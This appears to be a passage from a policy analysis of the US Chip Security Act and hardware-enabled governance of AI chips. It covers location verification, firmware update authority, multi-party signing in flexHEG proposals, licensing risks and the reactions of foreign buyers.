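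The bill calls the second of these an attestation, meaning a statement by a company rather than a signature produced by a chip. A US company that makes such a statement must certify that it or its subsidiaries keep continuous and secure control of the chips, including during repairs and disposal. An American cloud company with its own data centre in Malaysia could certify this, but a distributor that resells chips probably could not. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) likewise lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms under the committee's version of the bill.

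Some supporters describe a stricter law than this. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* says exported chips would have to be "equipped with location-verification mechanisms", which fits the original bill much better than the June amendment. Under the amendment, inspectors could count the chips in a building once or twice a year without using the chips' keys.

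The bills' effect would depend largely on which methods Commerce accepts. The secretary may set different requirements for different regions and companies, so a data centre in Hanoi could face inspections while one in Malaysia relies on pings. An unverified company statement resembles the inventory tools that CSET found insufficiently secure.

Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, points out that the bill calls the inspections "periodic" and doesn't require surprise visits, so a company that knows the date could move chips in or out beforehand. Commerce could add surprise visits in its regulations without any change to the bill.

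### What the second stage could still become

If Congress enacted the June text in December 2026, Commerce would have to report on possible mechanisms by July 2027, propose rules by September and issue the final rule by December. It would have to complete the second-stage assessment by December 2028, and could require better mechanisms until two years after completing it, or December 2030 at the latest. The secretary would have to repeat the assessment annually for three more years, which appears to allow further requirements until late 2033.

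The first rule may require only techniques that were feasible at enactment, so it has to work with chips much as they are. The second stage has no such restriction. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a guarantee processor on a network card could be ready by 2030 if work began now, so Commerce could plausibly require parts that don't exist today.

It is less clear what the bill could require. It no longer lists workload verification as something to study, but it still lists "any other method" of preventing unauthorised use. A secretary could study workload verification under that heading, and could probably argue that a version that only reports on workloads doesn't hinder the chip. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, for example, caused no measurable slowdown.

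The June amendment says that nothing in it may be construed to direct the secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability, such as a kill switch or geofencing, or that meaningfully undermine its cybersecurity. Supporters cite a clause of this kind as a safeguard. The clause means that the Act wouldn't order a kill switch, but it doesn't expressly forbid the secretary from requiring one. The amendment also preserves the secretary's enforcement powers under other laws. A court might well find that the Act gives no authority for a shut-off mechanism, but an explicit ban from Congress would settle the question.

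The clause on hardware has a similar gap because it covers only location mechanisms that require physical changes to the chip. A tamper-resistant enclosure that protects the device key may not count as a location mechanism, even if location checks benefit from it.

The change from "must" to "may" is probably more important than either clause. In both the original and the June text, the secretary decides whether a mechanism is appropriate. The original would then oblige the secretary to require it, but the June text would let the secretary publish a favourable finding every year and require nothing. The secretary could also waive all the Act's requirements on the grounds that they place an undue burden on American competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security, if existing export-control powers haven't dealt with competition from foreign chips. Congress would get 30 days' notice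 and a quantitative justification.

The bill requires Commerce's reports to recommend whether companies could export more freely to some countries in return for building security mechanisms into their chips. This is a cautious version of the export exemption discussed in RAND's 2024 working paper.

### Foster's licensing bill

According to Reuters, Foster was planning a separate bill in 2025 that would go further. It would direct regulators to prevent unlicensed chips from starting, which would in effect require an operating licence.

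The Chip Security Act has never required a way to stop chips from working. The closest it came was an instruction to study ways of changing illicitly acquired chips, and the 2025 drafts removed that instruction. It seems right for Congress to debate a power to stop chips separately instead of adding it to a tracking rule as an "enhancement".

### From the committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The week before, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026).

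Supporters then turned to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The Senate Armed Services Committee had reported its version, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4784* (2026), on 15 June. Huizenga offered his amendment in the House at the end of June. The House passed its version of the NDAA on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026), but that doesn't show whether it had adopted Huizenga's amendment.

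Accounts of the Senate bill are easy to misread. On 14 July, the Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) announced that the bill included the AI OVERWATCH Act, a related measure. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report that the same office reposted the next day, said that a forthcoming package of changes would include the Chip Security Act too, but it relied on unnamed sources and described much as "still in flux". Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) also described a move to include three measures, not a finished law. In November, the Chip Security Act was still only under consideration for the Senate bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

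Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last known obstacle to including the chip measures in the defense bill. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026), quoting Politico, reports that he signalled his support for the first time on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures and that Scott's approval was the last they needed. As of 4 December, the leaders had not released the package, and both chambers still had to vote on it.

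It was also unclear which text negotiators would use. PolicyRisk's summary of S. 1705 still includes the 180-day deadline and workload verification, because the Senate bill hadn't advanced since its introduction. Faisal describes a requirement for "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which sounds more like the narrower House versions. But if negotiators have kept the Senate's second stage, the law would require considerably more than the June amendment.

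The other two bills in the package address gaps that location checks leave open. The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Faisal reports that it also targets Chinese companies that use chips in foreign data centres over the internet, so it would deal with remote rental through a rule about customers. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips.

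### The dispute over feasibility

The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, wants confidence that exported chips don't reach the Chinese military. Huizenga says the bill scales up good security practices that already exist. But in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In another statement, quoted in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, it warned that rushed rules on "complex, costly, and unproven" features could damage global trust in American chips.

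Foster says that Nvidia was more positive in private. He told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up, the company's representatives responded "yeah, of course we can do this", but that they never put anything in writing. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), which relays the same interview, reports that Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's requests to confirm this.

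Foster's recollection is weak evidence by itself, since he is promoting the bill and nobody else has confirmed the conversation. But it is consistent with Nvidia's announcement, less than three weeks after the interview appeared, of the location requirement for overseas cloud providers that IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports. It is also hard to call a bill "potentially infeasible" when it accepts inspections, which need no new technology. "Untested" is fairer, because nobody has yet run timed pings on hundreds of thousands of exported chips while smugglers tried to defeat them.

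Some companies support the bill, including GeoComply, which checks that customers of services such as Amazon Prime Video and FanDuel are in permitted places. It signed a letter in favour of the bill and called better location verification a straightforward win for security and industry. GeoComply knows the technology, but it also sells location checks and would stand to gain from a law that requires them.

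The Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees to write regulations, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Its estimate doesn't mention running landmarks or inspecting data centres around the world. It also leaves out what exporters would spend on the mechanisms, because the law on federal mandates doesn't count new conditions for an export licence. The only private cost it includes is for supplying information, which the office expects to stay below $214 million a year. The estimate therefore doesn't settle the industry's complaint about expense. A full verification programme could cost much more than $12 million, with companies paying most of the difference.

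### Location without weight security

The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 covered both chips and model weights. Its security conditions for foreign data centres let governments ask the same operator to account for its chips and protect the models running on them.

The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the framework, and the Chip Security Act covers only chips. No version of the act requires protection for model weights, so an operator could pass every inspection with confidential computing switched off.

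The two aims may conflict in practice, because Fleet Intelligence doesn't attest machines in confidential-computing mode, which keeps weights secret. If Commerce accepted Fleet Intelligence's attestation as part of a location check, operators would have a reason to turn that mode off, unless Nvidia first made attestation work with it.

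## Who controls the module's rules

A law can settle what a module does on the day a company exports the chip. After that, the module runs any firmware with the right signature, because secure boot checks who signed the code, not what the code does. Whoever signs the updates can therefore replace a mild rule with a severe one on the same hardware. Over the chip's working life, control of updates matters more than the first set of rules.

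### One chip, three firmware versions

A hypothetical accelerator near Kuala Lumpur runs version 7 of its firmware, which has no licence check or workload limit. The manufacturer signs the firmware and follows its own government's instructions. The chip's module signs and returns random numbers sent by a landmark in Singapore.

The government then decides to require licences. The manufacturer signs version 8, which adds the licensing authority's public key, a licence check after secure boot, a meter that counts clock cycles, and a record of used licences in secure memory. Installing it also raises the rollback counter, so the owner can't return to version 7. From then on, the chip halts when its licence runs out. The authority can require the chip to reply promptly to the landmark before each renewal, which needs no further change on the chip.

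Two years later, the government wants to limit training. Version 9 could cap how many other chips the accelerator sets up encrypted links with, or make the meter count arithmetic operations instead of clock cycles. Both limits are crude. A limit on the operations used to train one model needs an interlock on the data path, which an update cannot add if the chip was built without one.

| Firmware | What it changes on the chip | If the owner doesn't install it |
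|---|---|---|
| Version 7, location reporting | Little or nothing, since the chip can already sign numbers | The chip works, but officials may inspect the site |
| Version 8, licence | Adds a public key, a licence check, a meter and a record of used licences | The chip works, but without later security fixes |
| Version 9, workload limit | Adds a cap on links or a meter for operations | The chip stops when its licence expires |

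The owner can refuse version 8 but not version 9, because a licence can specify a minimum firmware version. Petrie and Aarne propose using this minimum to enforce updates on chips with no internet connection. The manufacturer could press owners to install version 8 by withholding support, and AI developers could stop sending weights to chips with older firmware, but an owner who resists still has a working chip. Owners therefore have more reason to oppose licensing than any other step, even if the first licences are free and unconditional.

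No government has announced such a sequence, though the second stage of the Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department study further mechanisms after location checks. Dropping location checks wouldn't rule out version 8, because accelerators already accept signed firmware and a manufacturer could go straight to it. Location reporting mainly adds things outside the chip, such as a register of owners and a routine for checking them, which would make a licensing scheme easier to run.

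### How several parties sign one update

A module can require more than one signature on an update. In Petrie and Aarne's procedure, the device stores the public keys of n authorised signers. It computes the hash of a proposed update, checks each signature against those keys, ignores unknown or repeated signers, and accepts the update once it has k valid signatures.

If five states hold keys and an update needs four signatures (n = 5, k = 4), any four states can pass an update and any two can block one. In general, blocking takes n − k + 1 signers. The threshold can vary with the type of change. Replacing the whole firmware might need a supermajority, while adjusting a number within a fixed range might need only a simple majority.

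An update can even change the list of signers. Dalrymple, who devised flexHEG, proposed in the talk *flexHEG* (2025) that a quorum should be able to change the quorum. One government could then start a scheme and later admit others without replacing the chips. But if any four of the five states can sign any update, they can also sign one that removes the fifth. A state joining such a scheme should insist that nobody can change the list without its signature.

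### Who can be coerced, and who can refuse

| Update authority | Who can be coerced | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The owner, by its government or its suppliers | The owner, who may lose future supplies or other parties' trust |
| Manufacturer | The manufacturer, by governments where it is based or sells, and customers through it | The manufacturer, and owners while updates are voluntary |
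| One government | Owners, and other states that depend on the chips | That government, though its courts may restrain it |
| Quorum of states | States that the others can outvote, and everyone without a vote | Any group of signers large enough to block an update |

Letting the owner control the module's rules works well for verification and binding commitments, but it gives outsiders no assurance about what happens after a commitment ends. The owner's government can still order the owner to adopt a rule, as it can order the owner to do other things.

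Manufacturers control the module's rules today. Their home governments can pressure them through legislation and export licences, and foreign governments can threaten their sales. A buyer therefore has to trust both the manufacturer and the governments that can influence it.

Export enforcement is simplest if one government controls the module's rules, but a foreign owner then has little protection if that government changes its policy. Alternatively, each country could license the chips on its own territory. If Malaysia licensed the chips in Malaysia, for example, Washington couldn't shut them down by refusing renewals. But the third flexHEG report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), warns that local licensing would give the local government substantially more power over individual users.

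For agreements between states, Aarne and Petrie favour a small group of major states or blocs that must all approve each change. Smaller states could share one seat. Requiring unanimity makes it hard for one country to use the rules for its own political ends. It also lets the member most willing to take risks block any precaution, and decisions may come too slowly for a fast-moving technology.

Majority voting is faster but lets a majority act against a single member. For example, they could slow down a type of chip that only one state uses, to make that state share its technology. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand a veto for this reason.

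A chip could instead accept a licence from any one of several states, so that it stops only if all of them refuse. This protects owners well but works poorly for export controls, because a single friendly government could license smuggled chips.

### When the signers disagree

Giving states a veto over new firmware is dangerous if devices lock when their owners don't update them regularly. If every state must sign the firmware and one refuses, every chip in the scheme eventually stops working. A state that had secretly learned to bypass the rules on its own chips could withhold its signature to disable everyone else's chips.

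Aarne and Petrie therefore propose letting fewer signers extend the life of the current version. Suppose the signers are three states. If one signature is enough for an extension, a state could agree to a stricter version in public and secretly extend the old version for its own data centres. If two signatures are needed, two states can refuse to sign until the third meets their demands.

Chips could expose a secret extension by attesting to their firmware version, but the state could claim that some chips had been lost in transit. Each state's signing key could also be kept inside a device that numbers everything it signs, so that the state can't sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

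They also use a simple model to ask whether two rival blocs would keep an agreement. Each bloc values the agreement at 1 and victory in an AI race at W. An uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe with probability p, and the bloc that breaks the agreement first has a chance q of winning if there is no catastrophe. Defeat and catastrophe both count as zero. Breaking the agreement pays only if

W(1 − p)q > 1

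With their example values of W = 1.5 and p = 0.1, cheating is worthwhile only if q exceeds about 74%. Under an agreement that relies on verification, the other bloc can respond as soon as it detects the breach, so q might stay near 50%. Enforced rules would keep restricting the other bloc's chips after the first bloc had found a way around them. If that raised q to 80%, the left side would be 1.08 and cheating would be worthwhile.

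The result depends heavily on guesses. If each bloc valued victory at 2 instead of 1.5, a 56% chance of winning would be enough to make cheating worthwhile. The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe, which makes cheating look less attractive than it may be. Still, the result gives states a reason to prefer verification even if they aren't worried about abuse of power.

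### FlexHEG's safeguards

According to Dalrymple, owners should be able to expect that an authority will never be able to use the hardware to spy on them covertly, no matter how it is updated. The authority could block some computations, but only under policies it had disclosed, so it would have no secret way to shut down an owner's service.

Disclosure is a limited safeguard. Dalrymple would allow new policies perhaps every ten minutes to respond to an AI emergency, too fast for owners to examine each one before it takes effect. Secret updates are also hard to rule out. A signature proves that somebody approved an update, but Petrie and Aarne note that proving nobody signed another would probably require evidence from every device that holds the signing key.

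Open designs let outsiders look for backdoors, though a published design can still hide a weakness. Aarne and Petrie cite speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two public encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They suggest having rival states design the hardware together and justify every choice to each other, particularly for the enclosure, because physical security is harder to verify mathematically than software.

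If rivals can't work together, each bloc could supply its own security processor, built to a common specification. The device would lock if the two processors gave different results. Each bloc could also build its own enclosure, with one fitted inside the other. Aarne and Petrie think buyers could tolerate the extra cost if it raised the overhead from, say, 5% to 10%. As with processors from three manufacturers, a single compromised processor could still stop the chip.

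Multi-party signatures and open designs restrain the people who write the rules. A module that verifies without enforcing limits their power further, because it only signs statements and the owner decides whether to send them. That protection depends on how the device handles updates.

### Compulsory updates are a way to stop the chip

One proposal would block a flexHEG device unless its owner installs new firmware every few months, to keep its security up to date. Even if the device otherwise only verifies, this would give the firmware's signers the same power as issuing an operating licence. If they published no update, the chip would stop. They could also add a restriction to the next version, which the owner would have to accept to keep using the chip.

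Petrie and colleagues recognise this problem and conclude that the best way to preserve the spirit of the original proposal would be to use flexHEG for verification without forced updates, perhaps with binding commitments.

Verification can work without forced updates, because signed statements can show which version a chip used. If version 3 has a flaw, an inspector can reject statements from that version, and the owner can decide whether to update to regain the inspector's trust. Enforcing rules requires forced updates, because owners would skip any update that restricted them.

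Where updates are compulsory, the interval between them limits how long an owner can keep running old firmware. Aarne and Petrie suggest perhaps one month for the earliest firmware, when bugs are most likely, and longer intervals later. Shorter intervals, like shorter licence terms, let the rules change sooner but leave owners more exposed. Anyone buying a module that "only verifies" should therefore find out what happens when its firmware gets old.

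### Rules about future rules

In the original flexHEG proposal, Dalrymple wanted a more ambitious safeguard against future abuse, with some updates irreversibly restricting later ones. The signers could, for instance, permanently give up the power to make a chip report to an authority. This would protect owners even from signers they didn't trust.

In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues judged that this was most likely infeasible, at least in early versions. Somebody would have to create a formal language for writing rules and use it to define terms such as "backdoor", "kill switch" and "phoning home". The language would need to be general enough to express rules that nobody has thought of yet, but simple enough for people to work out what it excludes. A bottom layer of firmware would reject forbidden updates. Its developers would have to get that layer right the first time, because nobody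 could update it.

Suppose the permanent rule says that no update may make the chip send its location to anyone. A later update requires a licence, and the authority gives licences only to owners who email proof of where their chips are. The update is allowed because the chip itself doesn't send its location, but the owner still has to report it. A stricter permanent rule could ban all licences, but that would also exclude uses the signers might want to keep.

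Dalrymple was more hopeful about the software. He pointed to HACMS, a US defence research project that ran from 2013 to 2017, as evidence that programmers can build systems with no exploitable software bugs, and he expected AI to make the necessary proofs much easier to produce. AI has since become far better at writing proofs that a computer can check, which makes reliable permanent firmware more plausible. But a proof only shows that the code matches a definition, so people would still need to define "backdoor" well. Proofs also can't make governments give up powers they want to keep, a political problem that Petrie and colleagues raise too.

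A *ratchet*, which lets rules become more permissive over time but never stricter, would be easier to build. Aarne and Petrie observe that voluntary updates have nearly this effect, because owners can choose to install only the updates that benefit them. They imagine that after a serious AI incident, states might ban all large workloads on new chips, then permit particular kinds as they learned which were safe.

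The ratchet protects owners from later restrictions, but it also prevents the signers from responding to new dangers or forcing owners to fix a loophole. Baseline rulesets have a similar weakness. A ratchet therefore works best if the first rules are very strict, but those are the rules buyers have the least reason to accept.

### Reporting as a condition of sale

Petrie and colleagues claim that verification-only devices "would not give states any coercive power that they did not already have". Aarne and Petrie add that users would always know what they were verifying and could refuse an illegal demand.

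Suppose a government permits chip sales only to companies that send a signed location report every month. A company can refuse without any penalty from the module, but it won't be able to buy more chips. Governments could already block exports, so this penalty isn't new, and the claim is correct in that narrow sense.

However, signed reports make the government's threat much more effective. Without them, officials have to send inspectors or trust the buyer, who can accept the condition and then ignore it. With cheap, reliable evidence, officials can impose conditions on far more sales and notice when someone breaks them. If the same hardware can report on workloads, they can later ask for those reports too. The claim is therefore too strong, because officials gain power when they can carry out a threat every month instead of rarely.

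Something similar has already happened with Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia first presented it as an "opt-in" service, but about a year later required foreign neoclouds to use it. No government had mandated this, though Congress was considering a mandate at the time.

The program's read-only design and public source code are useful protections against hidden functions, but they don't help a cloud company that objects to any reporting and needs more Nvidia chips.

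Verification without compulsory updates increases a government's power, but it is much less coercive than licensing. If a company that owns 10,000 accelerators stops reporting, it may lose its next order and perhaps technical support, but all 10,000 continue to work. Since older chips stay useful at the frontier for about three or four years, the company has time to negotiate, go to court or look for another supplier. Under a licensing scheme, it could lose the use of all 10,000 within weeks.

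### How foreign buyers have reacted

China has objected most openly. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. According to CSIS, the regulator cited claims from American experts. Weeks earlier, the Trump administration had reversed a restriction on selling the H20 to China.

Even a buyer who believes Nvidia's denial about the H20 as sold can't be sure what a later signed update might do. To trust such updates, the buyer would need confidence that Nvidia could resist a future order from Washington.

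Nvidia's statement of 30 November 2026 may make that harder. In it, Nvidia expressed confidence in Congress to decide which chips may go to countries of concern, and announced a national-security team, led by a new vice president, to work with the intelligence community. This may reassure American legislators, but a foreign government could reasonably take it as evidence that Nvidia's signature isn't independent of the United States.

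The effect on purchases is unclear. CSIS calls the summons an early example of diplomatic and commercial backlash but gives no figures for later H20 sales. Any fall in sales would also be hard to attribute to the summons, because American policy on the H20 had just changed and China had already used earlier export controls to justify investment in its own chip companies, including Biren and Moore Threads.

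There is even less evidence about allied buyers. CSIS compares AI chips with the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland decided against or reconsidered buying, for reasons including rising costs, a wish for strategic autonomy and concerns about American control through the jet's software. CSIS expects companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel to benefit if buyers come to see American chips as politically encumbered. But it names no ally that has rejected an AI chip because of location verification.

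Buyers who distrust American chips may also have few alternatives. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* puts Huawei's production at 200,000 AI chips a year, compared with estimated Chinese demand for 1.8 million H20s. Those figures appear to date from 2025, and Huawei's output may have grown since. While supply is short, governments that distrust American chips are more likely to fund their own than to cancel orders, so their distrust could take years to affect American sales.

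### Whether verification would permit more exports

Supporters of the Chip Security Act argue that location checks would help American companies sell more chips abroad. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says BIS must currently either restrict exports broadly, which encourages buyers to choose Chinese products, or approve more sales and accept more smuggling. If companies could prove that their chips had stayed in authorised places, BIS could approve more sales and focus its limited staff on suspicious cases.

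Petrie and colleagues argue that better security from flexHEG could let companies deploy chips and protected models in places that governments now consider too risky. This would open new markets and spread the benefits of AI more widely.

This argument is strongest for countries such as Malaysia, where American officials mainly worry that somebody will move the chips elsewhere. It is much weaker for China, where they object to the intended buyers. It also depends on the US government relaxing its controls in return for location checks, which the Chip Security Act doesn't oblige it to do. Accepting the checks helps a buyer who would otherwise get no chips, but only adds a condition for one who can already buy them freely.

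A voluntary scheme could serve the first kind of buyer without imposing checks on the second. CSIS recommends faster access to American technology for companies that agree to verification. It also recommends that NIST review on-chip mechanisms with industry and allies before Congress requires any.

The bargain would be more attractive if it also covered future firmware. A seller could promise in the contract that no update would add a licence check or another way to stop the chip. If updates were voluntary, the buyer could enforce that promise by refusing any version that broke it.
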